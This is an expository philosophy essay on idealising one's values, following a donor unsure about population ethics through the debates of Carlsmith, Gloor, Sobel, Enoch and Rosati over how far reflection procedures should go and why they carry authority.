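# Idealising one's own values: how much it should depend on present confidence and on convergence

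## What it means to idealise one's values

A person's idealised values are what they would value after some specified improvement, such as more information, more time to think, or fewer contradictions among the things they want. Philosophers have used the idea to explain what makes anything valuable. Someone who is unsure what to aim at can also use it in practice, by asking what a wiser version of themselves would want and acting on their best guess. People who find this sensible still disagree about how far the imagined improvement should go, and how much weight the result should have relative to what the person already cares about.

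A donor with a large sum to give away is sure that she wants to help others but unsure about population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and whether it is good to create happy people. One charity treats a disease that blinds people now alive. Another works to lower the risk of human extinction, and most of the good it could do lies in the lives of people who would otherwise never exist. She currently thinks that nobody loses anything by never existing, so she leans towards the charity that prevents blindness. But she isn't confident in this view, and she suspects that she might think differently after studying the arguments for ten years. She can act on her present view or on her best guess at the view she would reach. If she gives that later view authority over her present one, she is deferring to reflection.

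Her certainty about helping does not settle the choice. Lukas Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, points out that nearly everyone accepts some moral claims, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong, but that these claims offer no evidence about population ethics. In the comments below a later essay, *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he suggests why population ethics is so hard. When a choice affects a fixed set of people, giving them what they want and care about is a fairly good account of helping them. That account is no longer enough when the choice affects who will exist, because the number of new people and what they will be like are both still open. Some possible people would be grateful to exist, while others would be happy but think that never existing would have been fine too.

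### Idealising subjectivism

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines idealising subjectivism, a theory that would give the donor's later view authority for a deep reason. On this theory, a thing is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and *because*, that person would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. Such value gives that person reasons to act, but it need not give anyone else any. Evaluative attitudes include desires, cares, judgements, commitments, intentions and plans, and different versions of the theory rest on different ones. Versions also differ over what idealisation involves. Some require full information, or a vivid grasp of what the facts are like. Others require consistency, the outcome of a long argument between different points of view, or the loss of desires that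 the person does not want to have.

Without the words "and because", the definition would also fit the theory's main rival, the view that some things are good whatever anyone thinks. Suppose that view is true, and that full information includes the facts about which things are good. A fully informed person would then value all and only the good things, so the "if and only if" would be true, but they would value those things because they were good. Idealising subjectivists hold instead that a thing is good, relative to someone, because that person's idealised self would value it. Their theory could still be right even if every idealised person valued the same things, provided that the shared attitudes explained why those things were good.

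Carlsmith gives eight short cases in which someone's present attitudes seem open to correction. In the simplest, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is actually a simple robot without consciousness, built by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in the way he does. His error is factual, and more information would correct it. He takes Doggo to the park out of a deeper concern for the happiness of creatures that can be happy. The trip doesn't serve that concern, but nothing in the story suggests that the concern itself needs revision.

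Francene's preferences are incoherent: she would rather holiday in New York than in San Francisco, in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than in New York. Say she holds a ticket to Los Angeles and will pay ten dollars for any swap she prefers. She pays to exchange it for San Francisco, again for New York, and a third time for Los Angeles, which leaves her with her original ticket and thirty dollars less. Carlsmith supposes that if she reflected on this weakness, she would rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles last. But consistency alone does not require that order. Dropping any one of her three preferences would break the circle, and each choice puts a different city first. We would need to know more about Francene to say which ranking is the improved version of her own.

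Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she did not. She has no false beliefs or circular preferences to correct. Most people would say that an idealised Harriet has lost the desire and kept the wish. That is a larger change than Alfred's, since it removes something she wants for its own sake, and does so on the basis of something else she wants.

The donor differs from all three because she is unsure what to value. She has no false beliefs about what the two charities do, she is not trading in circles, and she has no desire she wants to be rid of, so it is harder to say what would count as her getting it right.

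### Being wrong about one's values

What the donor could get wrong depends on a dispute in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and of what, if anything, makes them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Some realists add that the facts do not depend on human thought and practice, and Carlsmith and Gloor discuss realism in this stronger sense. If this stronger realism is correct, there is a fact about whether it is good to bring happy people into existence, and the donor does not know what it is. Reflection would help her find out, as a better telescope helps an astronomer. Realism also fits the ordinary thought that the wrongness of slavery is more than a matter of taste, and that people can sincerely condemn something and later discover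 that it did not deserve condemnation.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this independent kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* covers three groups. Noncognitivists think moral judgements do not aim at truth; for A. J. Ayer, someone who calls theft wrong expresses disapproval and asserts nothing. Error theorists think moral judgements aim at truth but are never true, much as an atheist thinks about claims that God loves us. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think these depend on us. For example, a diamond priced at $1,000 would be worth more if everyone thought it was, whereas it consists of carbon whatever people believe. Idealising subjectivism fits best with non-objectivism, but it makes value depend on attitudes people would have and may not have yet.

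That difference leaves room for error. A single buyer can misjudge the price of a diamond, because the price depends on many other people. If value is relative to one person, nobody else's attitudes can correct hers. If the donor's present attitudes fixed what was valuable relative to her, her leaning would be right for as long as she had it, and "might I be wrong?" would mean only "might I change?". Anti-realists who want to keep the first question therefore have to say what she could be wrong about. One answer is that she can be wrong about her idealised values, which are what she would value if she were wiser and better informed.

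Gloor, an anti-realist himself, gives this answer in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He does not think his own changes of mind were random, and he would like to count at least some of them as insights rather than failures to hold on to his goals. His feeling of having made progress is weak evidence for this, since someone converted by clever rhetoric would probably feel the same. Still, the feeling can be right or wrong on this account, which it could not be on a view that considered only present attitudes.

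This view leaves less room for error than realism would, because people can err only against standards that are in some sense their own. Carlsmith accepts that an ideally coherent agent could set out to maximise suffering, or to eat as many bricks as possible, and make no mistake relative to its own values. He regards such cases as immediate implications of the theory and directs his criticism elsewhere.

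A person can defer to reflection without accepting idealising subjectivism. The theory is about what makes things valuable, while deference is a policy for deciding how to act. Gloor thinks the policy makes sense whether or not moral realism is true. If there are independent moral facts, a wiser and better-informed self has the best chance of finding them. If there are none, most people still care what that self would value. So the donor can leave the metaethics unresolved, but she still has to decide how far to trust the person she might become.

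### Procedures, convictions and under-defined values

"What I would think after long reflection" is too vague to act on until someone says what the reflection involves. A reflection procedure is the hypothetical process that produces idealised values. Gloor divides it into an environment, which is the resources available, and a strategy, which is how the person uses them. The donor might imagine an environment with ten free years, a good library and a few patient philosophers to argue with. Her strategy includes whether she starts with the arguments against her present view, whom she listens to, and when she stops.

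Idealisation is more conservative the more it protects present values or stays close to the present self. For example, the donor could let the ten years change her mind about population ethics but rule out in advance any result in which she no longer cared about other people. At its most extensive, idealisation may revise any value and take the person far beyond their present abilities. In what Gloor calls "open-minded" reflection, the person leaves all values open, tries to learn as much as possible, favours no view in advance, and puts off making up their mind. Most people who imagine reflecting on their values would probably place themselves somewhere between these extremes.

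A conservative strategy protects convictions, which are views about what to value that a person expects to keep and guards against unwanted change. Gloor contrasts them with his dislike of beetroot, which he thinks is very unlikely to change. If he joined a community where liking beetroot was fashionable and pressure from friends gradually changed his taste, his prediction would be wrong, but he would not much mind. He would mind a great deal if similar pressure changed his moral convictions. People do sometimes give up a conviction, and they may not regret it if they endorse how it happened.

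The donor has a conviction about helping others but none about population ethics. There may be an answer that she would reach under any sensible version of the procedure but has not found yet. Or there may be no such answer. She might still be undecided after ten years, or she might become confident in one view if she read one author first and equally confident in the opposite view if she read another first. If nothing true of her makes one of these outcomes correct, her values on this point are under-defined, meaning that no unique answer follows from everything there is to know about her. A person can hardly tell this condition from ordinary ignorance by introspection.

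Values can also be under-defined to different degrees, often without doing any harm. If every view the donor might reach favoured the same charity, it would make no difference to her gift that her values were under-defined. Here it does make a difference, so it matters to her whether the values that reflection would produce agree, which is called convergence. Convergence may hold across several runs of the same procedure, across different procedures, or across different people, and one sort does not guarantee the others. The donor might reach the same view on every run while her brother, reflecting just as carefully, reached the opposite view on every run of his. Her values would then be fully defined, but they would still disagree with his.

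### The exchange between Gloor and Carlsmith

In a June 2021 essay, Carlsmith describes idealising subjectivism as something like his best guess in metaethics, but explains why he doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard of value. Different idealisations may lead to different values, and he finds no satisfactory way to single out one idealisation as correct. He considers a more relaxed response, which is to hope that the various procedures roughly agree and to tolerate some vagueness where they do not. He concludes that people can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers, but have to decide for themselves how far to follow the advice.

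Gloor discussed this response in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Carlsmith had also posted the essay. He called it an excellent strategy for people without strong views about their values, and for people who have strong views in outline but are unsure of the details. His example of the second group was someone who, like the donor, is confident of wanting to be altruistic but unsure about population ethics. He objected to the further claim that rationality requires everyone to bet on convergence. He argued that people with firm convictions have something to lose by deferring, because a poorly understood procedure might replace values they think worth fighting for. They could still use a conservative procedure to fill in the details without letting it change their convictions.

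Carlsmith replied briefly that he found it plausible, at first sight, that greater confidence in one's values favours conservatism about idealising them. He could also imagine people who are very uncertain about their values choosing conservatism, and he thought it possible that conservatism is "just generally pretty reasonable" here. He did not argue for either point, but both bear on Gloor's proposal, in which the case for conservatism grows stronger with a person's confidence. If conservatism is reasonable for nearly everyone, confidence may matter much less than Gloor supposes, and even the donor, who has no conviction about population ethics to protect, might have grounds to be conservative about idealising her values.

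The exchange leaves her unsure whether to ask what she would think after ten years of careful thought, still recognisably herself, or what some far more capable successor would think. She also needs to know whether being sure of a value is a reason to shield it from reflection or only a fact about her present state of mind. And if different versions of her would disagree, she has to decide how much that should matter to the choice she makes now.

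## How an idealisation procedure works and how far it can go

Every reflection procedure starts from someone's present values and adds something to them. Somebody makes decisions along the way, and the process stops at some point and yields a set of values. The donor's ten years with a library and a few philosophers would be a modest version. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor describes a far richer one called "My favorite thinking environment". It shows how much a person has to decide before anything counts as the result.

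### From starting values to a result

Carlsmith compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot that stores its goal. An engineer could make Clippy much cleverer without changing the slot, and be sure that its goal hadn't changed. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together with no clear boundaries, so nobody could improve the donor's thinking and leave her values exactly as they were. She can still pick something to protect, such as her concern for others, but that is a choice about the procedure.

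Gloor's imagined person lives somewhere comfortable and has as much time as she likes. Her adviser is a superintelligent AI that knows the various schools of philosophy and tries not to favour any values. Gloor accepts that it can't be wholly neutral, because it needs some method for doing philosophy. It answers her questions and sets up experiments in virtual reality, many of them with simulated copies of herself. One copy might read the moral philosopher Derek Parfit before the blog LessWrong, and another might read them in the reverse order. Other copies could live as members of a different ethnic group or grow up in a poorer family, to help her look for biases from her own upbringing. She can give a copy greater intelligence or new types of emotion. She can also talk to simulated historical figures and study the conclusions other people reached through reflection.

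The copies write up what they have learned, and she weighs their reports. If a copy's insight is too hard to put into writing, she may let that copy choose her values. Gloor's design leaves the person in charge as far as possible, but other designs would not. For example, the adviser could write a long series of yes-or-no questions and use her answers to assign her a type of values, much as a personality quiz does. Gloor would not want this, because he would understand too little of the process to control where it led, though he grants that its designer could reliably rule out fanatical results.

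She also chooses when to stop. She still has to make judgements when she has more information and cleverer copies, and Gloor thinks that many people would keep worrying that they were reasoning in the wrong way. To produce a result, even an open-minded strategy has to become more conservative towards the end, as the person settles on some principles.

The result is a precise specification of values, which she gives to the adviser. It might be a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. But she should not just copy what her idealised self would want for itself. In an example from a LessWrong article co-written by the user crazy88, someone wants to go to the cinema and needs to look up when the film starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time, so it has no desire to look it up. Several philosophers therefore ask what the idealised self would *advise*.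 Peter Railton identified a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he could contemplate his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. So the donor should ask which charity her wiser self would want her to support now, with her present money and knowledge.

### What the present self can check

Correcting a person's factual beliefs is the step in idealisation that changes them least. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty man who no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it holds poison. He can examine the evidence himself, and the fact matters to him because he already wants to stay alive. Facts about oneself can be harder to use. In Carlsmith's example, Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from a desire to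 impress her friend Beatrice. She can check where the feeling came from, but that doesn't settle whether its origin discredits it, since many people have come to care about good causes through their friends.

Sometimes a person knows a fact without feeling its force. In Carlsmith's example, Denny knows that giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would be expected to save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano. Carlsmith supposes that Denny would rather donate if he imagined those lives more vividly. The philosopher Richard Brandt based a definition of "good" on this kind of exercise. According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Brandt held that a thing is good if one would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, a person draws on logic and the accepted science of the day, and repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of information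 that would have a specific effect on a desire.

Brandt saw that so much repetition might wear away almost any learned liking. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that the exercise would actually diminish it. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, raises two objections. The first is that "would actually" still refers to an exercise that nobody has carried out. The second is that such a method separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

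More vividness is not always an improvement, either. Ernesto, trapped by a boulder, will die unless he cuts off his own hand, and he desperately doesn't want to. Carlsmith supposes that Ernesto would want himself to do it if he could reflect dispassionately. Unlike Denny, who needs to feel more, Ernesto needs to feel less, and neither of them could learn this from the facts alone. The donor can try some of this herself by picturing a child going blind, then a crowded city three centuries from now, and noticing which affects her more, though she can't work out from her reaction how long to dwell on each.

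A person can remove incoherence from their beliefs without adding new ones. Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would give up the last. Another person might keep it and stop buying suits. Giovanni can confirm that his beliefs conflict and inspect every possible repair in advance, because each repair leaves only beliefs he already holds. As in Francene's case, consistency alone doesn't determine which repair is best.

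Arguments can lead someone further from their starting values. Carlsmith imagines Cindy, an average utilitarian, who wants to raise the average level of wellbeing. Her view favours adding people who suffer slightly less to a world where everyone suffers terribly, because that would raise the average. After learning about implications like this, she decides to raise total wellbeing instead. She can check each step as she takes it and ask for the best replies. But she can't check the arguments she has yet to meet, and a series of steps that each look sound may take her to a view she would have rejected at the start.

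The donor has to rely more on testimony when the procedure involves new experiences. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between a religious and a secular life, or between a life that develops the intellect and one that develops empathy. Whichever life we choose, we come to value some of what it contains. The donor could send one copy into a convent and another into a laboratory, but each would write its report after the experience had changed it. If she then lets a copy decide for her because it can't put its insight into words, she can inspect little beyond the design of the experiment.

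Enlarging the mind removes most of the remaining checks. She could test the new mind's predictions to learn how much it knew about the world. She could also enlarge herself in small steps and stop whenever one looked bad. But each new self would judge the next step by its own standards, and after enough steps her present self would have approved only the first few.

### Galaxy Joe and the ghost

Philosophers often require an idealised person to have "full information". Carlsmith thinks this would take memory and powers of representation vastly beyond any human's, though philosophers often write as if a few modest improvements would be enough. He imagines a version of himself, called galaxy Joe, with an optimal brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe might not be the same person as Carlsmith, but Carlsmith doubts that this matters to the theory, which could require only that galaxy Joe's psychology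 developed out of Carlsmith's.

Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world. In it, patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something Carlsmith has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says that it is "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead. He can see the appeal, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

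By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him. From this he can learn what the process would do to him, but not whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has simply become an alien. He imagines someone deciding whether to euthanise a dog called Fido, and asks if they should consult a galaxy-brained being that had developed from Fido. It seems strange to give such a being much authority over what is good for the dog. Unlike dogs, many people want to become wiser, which may matter because it gives them some connection to a wiser self. But wanting to be wiser is very different from wanting to become galaxy Joe.

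Communication is a problem too. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues against Railton that a fully informed self could not reasonably want a person to acquire a desire unless that person had some rational way of acquiring it. The informed self's recommendations are therefore limited by what it can reliably convey. If Shemmer is right, galaxy Joe cannot reasonably want Carlsmith to desire the mirrored world unless he can show Carlsmith what is good about it.

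Carlsmith has more trust in a "ghost" version of himself. It floats free of his body, travels anywhere in space and time, and has unlimited energy and patience. It can change things and replay history to see what would have happened. Other people's lives are real and vivid to it even when he has forgotten about them. But it is not much cleverer than he is, and it can't understand anything his own brain could not. It works alone, makes no copies and does not modify itself. He says these limits make him trust it more, because he knows what he is dealing with. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

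A ghost of this sort could follow the patients whose sight the donor's money saved, then visit the people who would live only if humanity survived. It would correct her guesses about both groups and make their lives vivid to her. But it might still be unsure whether the future people would have lost anything by never existing, because it couldn't learn that by looking at their lives.

Carlsmith also imagines giving the ghost more freedom. It can copy itself, use any technology, create new creatures and try out changes to its own mind while many other copies watch in case an experiment goes wrong. The ghosts may build a parliament, a civilisation or a galaxy-sized brain, and eventually they report what they value. Early on, he would be strongly inclined to defer to them. As they became harder to understand, he would still hope that they did well, but he would begin to lose confidence in their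 values. In the end, he thinks, asking whether they were still right would be more like deciding on an answer than discovering one.

### Learning and manipulation

This sort of doubt can also arise from changes much smaller than a mind growing to the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith supposes that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and that he, an altruist, learns it would convert him too. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. One could say that it brainwashes its readers or that it reveals a more compelling vision of life. He would take the second view after reading it, but one would expect that in either case.

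In another of Carlsmith's examples, people who spend time in a machine that induces bliss come to regard this as the highest good. The machine gives their brains very strong reward signals, though of the same kind as those from travel, good food or romantic love. Carlsmith currently prioritises things other than pleasure. If he tried the machine and changed his mind, he might have become an addict happy with his addiction, or he might have learned how good, relative to him, these experiences are.

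He considers a test that would separate persuasion from manipulation by asking whether the process would have worked whatever its content. If a fiery orator, or a complex pattern of pixels, could convince a person of anything, the fact that it has convinced them of one particular claim gives little support to that claim. The test explains what is wrong with hypnosis or a blow to the head, if these could instil one value as easily as another.

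But the egoist novel passes the test, because it persuades through what it says about egoism and would not have the same effect with an altruistic message. Some ideas may be dangerous because of their content, so the test is too narrow to catch every kind of manipulation. It also counts against some attachments that most people regard as legitimate. Someone who loves her family and home town would probably have loved different ones if she had grown up with them. People usually distrust an all-purpose persuader because its success has no connection with the truth. Idealising subjectivists can't give this reason in the case of basic values, because they think there is no independent truth about them.

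In Gloor's environment, the donor could send in copies of herself before reading the novel. She could learn how robust the conversion was by having one copy read the novel, another read it together with the best reply, and a third read the reply first. If the conversion disappeared once a copy saw a decent reply, it would look like the work of rhetoric. A conversion that survived every reply would be more impressive, but sufficiently effective manipulation would survive them too.

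### Whether one mind could compare every life

In the 1990s, philosophers debated whether anyone could have the knowledge that idealisation seems to require. The debate was about full-information accounts, which hold, roughly, that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she fully understood the lives open to her, intellectually and imaginatively. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable.

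Sobel's argument, as crazy88 and a co-author summarise it, begins with the claims that one can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Someone who had just spent forty years in a monastery could hardly find out what a gambler's life is like for a gambler. Sobel thinks the most plausible remedy is amnesia. The idealised person lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, so she may still be unable to judge it properly. The process might also drive her insane. One could stipulate that she stays sane, but a person who could go through this unharmed may be too unlike the original person to set the standard for that person's good.

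Sobel adds that a person's outlook changes over time, so there would be a different idealised self for each moment, and these selves might give conflicting advice. An idealised self used to something like perfection might also see the ordinary person's life as we might see our own after severe mental damage. It might conclude that the person would be better off dead, even if her life was good by ordinary standards.

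The LessWrong article considers an alternative, a parliament in which simulated versions of the person develop along different paths from different starting points, and some of them then vote and trade with one another. Nobody has to live several lives or lose any memories, and the vote combines the conflicting voices. However, no member has experienced all the lives, so each may misjudge the others, and a parliament chosen at random might be full of people whose lives had driven them mad. Nor does the parliament obviously stop its members from looking down on ordinary lives. The co-authors think that such flaws might be fatal to a theory of what makes things valuable but acceptable in a method for roughly finding out what a person values. Sobel's objections are therefore more damaging to idealising subjectivism than to the donor, who needs only better guidance than she has now.

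Rosati doubts that the idea of an idealised adviser is coherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates the problem with two kinds of choice. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves one's tastes as they were, but choosing between a lifetime of attending closely to other people's feelings and a lifetime of stubbornly ignoring them also means deciding which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that this shows how hard such an adviser is to imagine, but does not prove that there could not be one.

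Rosati's other objection is that even if the adviser is possible, people may have no reason to listen to it. To understand how much a blunt person hurts her friends, the adviser needs empathy. If the person herself has none, the adviser's empathetic wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to. Rosati also argues that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count as part of her motivations. The adviser could then appeal to the blunt person's wish to be kinder, if she has one, but would otherwise still have little to appeal to.

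Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), raises the related worry that the limitations full-information accounts remove fundamentally shape how we value things. For example, people may value loyalty to a few friends partly because they have time for only a few. A being with unlimited time might see nothing special in such loyalty, and it isn't obvious that people who live seventy or eighty years should take that being's advice on friendship.

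Norlin suggests a less demanding standard that Rosati might accept, on which "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing. Carlsmith's original ghost nearly meets this standard, because it learns an enormous amount but can't understand anything he couldn't. The ghost would still have trouble comparing lives that require different personalities, but an adviser with the donor's own capacities is more likely to give her reasons she can recognise.

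### Judgement calls and pitfalls

Even a modest procedure requires choices that have no neutral option. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor points out that years of reflecting alone could make a person lonely and bored, which might affect her conclusions. If she brings other people, she may want to impress them, or give extra weight to the values of those she loves. She also has to meet the arguments in some order, and that order may influence what she concludes. Without competition, and so without any need to signal loyalty or intelligence, she might think more carefully, but she might also adopt extreme values that she could never motivate herself to live by in ordinary life.

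Gloor's environment also has no poor people to help and no factory farms to close down, so the donor will feel none of the desperation that leads some people to devote their lives to urgent problems. He expects reflection there to feel more like writing a long-planned novel than pursuing a mission. A person might become more attached to protecting a future utopia than to fighting present injustices. After ten years in which nobody near her was going blind, the donor might favour the charity that reduces extinction risk, and she could easily mistake the effect of her surroundings for the effect of the arguments. She could visit a hospital every week to correct for this, but that is also a choice, and it might push her the other way.

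Gloor treats another group of problems as pitfalls that a person could in theory avoid. The person might ask for a simulation to learn about different pleasures, then spend centuries in it and forget their ideals. The strange environment might cause them to break down, or to impulsively lock in some set of values just to end the process. Copies of them might refuse to take part in the experiments. An attacker could simulate the person's reflection to try to influence its outcome. The person could guard against some of these dangers by setting time limits or asking trusted people to keep watch.

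The same list includes unfairly persuasive arguments, which succeed by exploiting the design of human minds and are harder to guard against. One of Gloor's examples is a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values to eat more of it, and would feel as though they had been convinced of a morality about sweets. The donor could tell her adviser not to search for the arguments that persuade the most people. But to avoid every unfair argument she would have to be able to recognise one, and the egoist novel shows how difficult that is. Gloor also lists subtle pressure from an adviser that wrongly believes it knows her values better than she does. If complete neutrality is impossible, as he suspects, she can reduce this pressure but not remove it.

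He is unsure how much the avoidable failures should count. A perfect reasoner would not fall into an addiction trap, but would also not need ten years to think about population ethics. The donor's fallibility is a reason to distrust both her present opinion and her ability to run a complicated procedure.

### What conservative idealisation avoids and forgoes

The donor can be conservative by limiting what she becomes or by protecting some of what she values. Suppose she keeps the mind she has and uses only facts, vivid imagination, coherence and arguments. If she changes her view, she will be able to explain why in terms her present self could follow. She won't need to live other lives and forget them, and the library will contain no bliss machine.

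It may well contain the egoist novel, though, and staying close to her present abilities won't protect her from the novel's influence. She also needs her rule that no result counts if she has stopped caring about other people. Such a rule is easiest to apply when her mind has not changed much. If a galaxy-sized donor claimed still to care about other people, but counted patterns of light as people, her present self could not tell whether the rule had been kept.

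Both kinds of conservatism can leave moral errors uncorrected. Gloor notes that intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to recognise moral catastrophes in their own time, and he thinks we should expect to discover more of them. A slaveholder who reflected under a rule protecting his belief in his right to own people would have kept that belief. But Gloor also observes that Jeremy Bentham, with an ordinary human mind, called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts in the late eighteenth century. Bentham's example suggests that people can correct serious moral errors without going far beyond human abilities, provided that they leave the mistaken values open to revision.

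An idealisation procedure can't show that human abilities are enough for every question. Gloor thinks future science may reveal that some categories people now use in moral reasoning are confused or incomplete. Population ethics could be an example. If a good answer depends on an experience the donor has ruled out, or on a concept no human mind can hold, she might finish her ten years with a coherent, well-informed view and no sign that anything was missing.

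## What could justify choosing one procedure over another

The donor could reflect for ten years with a library, or she could leave the question to copies of herself who would build a much larger mind. If there were independent facts about population ethics, she could compare these procedures by how likely each was to find them. Someone who denies that there are such facts needs another reason for preferring one procedure. They may even need a reason to idealise at all, rather than letting people's present attitudes determine what is valuable relative to those people.

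### The watch and the time

David Enoch put this challenge to subjectivists in *Why Idealize?* (2005), and Sobel tried to answer it in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Enoch's main example is a watch. We charge its battery and clean its mechanism because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Suppose instead that whatever the watch showed was the right time. A watch with a failing battery would then be as accurate as any other, so accuracy would give us no reason to repair it. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in the same position. If a person's attitudes make things valuable, there is no prior fact about value that better attitudes would track more reliably.

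Another possible reason to idealise is that it gives more plausible verdicts. In an example of Sobel's, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. A theory based on her present desires implies that the marriage would be good for her, while one based on informed desires does not. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealised desires give the right verdicts, but replies that many theories could do the same, so a good theory needs something else in its favour. Without it, he thinks, subjectivists are just starting from present desires and patching the theory whenever it gives a bad result.

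Ordinary practice might supply the missing reason. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the desires we then have more. The philosopher David Lewis defended idealisation in this way. Sobel reports Enoch's reply that the practice is better explained by a belief, perhaps a false one, that there are independent facts about value and that full imagination helps us track them. If so, the practice shows that people think like realists, so it doesn't help subjectivists justify idealisation.

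A subjectivist could accept this and propose a revision: we would go on imagining our options carefully but give up the belief in independent facts. Enoch concedes that his arguments don't count against this revisionary approach. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, many prominent idealisers, including Lewis, Brandt and Railton, offered their theories in this spirit. But the concession supports modest idealisation more than extensive idealisation, because a revisionist can keep people's existing practice of imagining their options and asking for advice, which doesn't include consulting minds they can't understand.

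### Wanting a thing as it is

Sobel's own answer begins with a test to find someone's favourite flavour of ice cream. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do this double-blind, with no idea which flavour should win. So they can improve the procedure without assuming that one flavour is her favourite regardless of what she would prefer after tasting them. The precautions do help to reveal an independent fact, but that fact is what each flavour is like for her to eat.

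Sobel thinks idealisation has the same purpose. There are facts about what it would be like to live in a certain marriage or follow a certain career, and these are not facts about value. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, had written of desires formed with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting what one wants. If the woman would stop wanting the marriage once she had such a forecast, she now wants a marriage she has falsely imagined, and in that sense, Sobel says, she doesn't really want the marriage as it is. If value depends on what she wants, it makes sense to give authority to desires that respond to what their objects are really like.

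Enoch also argued that subjectivists have a special reason to favour actual desires, because their theory was supposed to connect a person's good with who she is now. Railton, for example, wanted to avoid an account of someone's good that she would find "intolerably alienating". Sobel replies that people don't usually feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the residents where to eat, and it would be very odd to refuse their advice because it might create new desires. But some present desires do feel alien. Harriet wishes she did not want her co-worker to suffer, so a theory that gave this desire full authority would hardly make her less alienated from her own good.

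Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returning to the point that philosophers who base value on human responses rarely count all of a person's actual responses. They privilege some, so they need a reason for the choice. Sobel's reason for preferring informed desires is that they are better fitted to their objects. A critic could still ask why a better-fitted desire should also make its object valuable, but that question challenges subjectivism as a whole, including versions that rely on present desires.

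### Informing a person and changing her

Sobel's reason supports more or less idealisation depending on how much someone must know to see what an option would be like. Sobel notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and that Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination. Neither required a person to know every truth, since many truths make no difference to how well a person understands an option. For example, the donor doesn't need to know how many stars are in a distant galaxy to understand what it is like to go blind.

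Sobel mentions a different rationale, which would favour adding information without any obvious limit. If reason discovers what is true and false, then desires formed with complete and accurate information have been influenced by reason as far as they can be. He sets the argument aside because it does not seem to be what most idealisers had in mind.

An ice-cream test also works partly because the taster only has to cleanse her palate to be ready for the next flavour. No similar step can prepare someone to have a first kiss again, to use Sobel's example. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast, so his earlier doubts about comparing every possible life limit the defence he gave in 2009.

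A person who uses the bliss machine learns exactly what bliss is like, but the machine may also change what she wants. Sobel's reason supports informing her, but it is harder to use it to justify changing her desires. His reply about alienation relies on the actual person's own motivations responding to a better understanding of her options. If the machine replaces those motivations, her new desires may be perfectly well informed without having come from them in this way.

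Sometimes a person can't take in the information without being transformed. Carlsmith can't understand galaxy Joe's world with his current brain, so he would need a larger one to get an accurate forecast of it. Sobel's reason gives some support to enlarging his mind, but only as a way of understanding the option. It doesn't show that he should accept whatever the larger mind wants.

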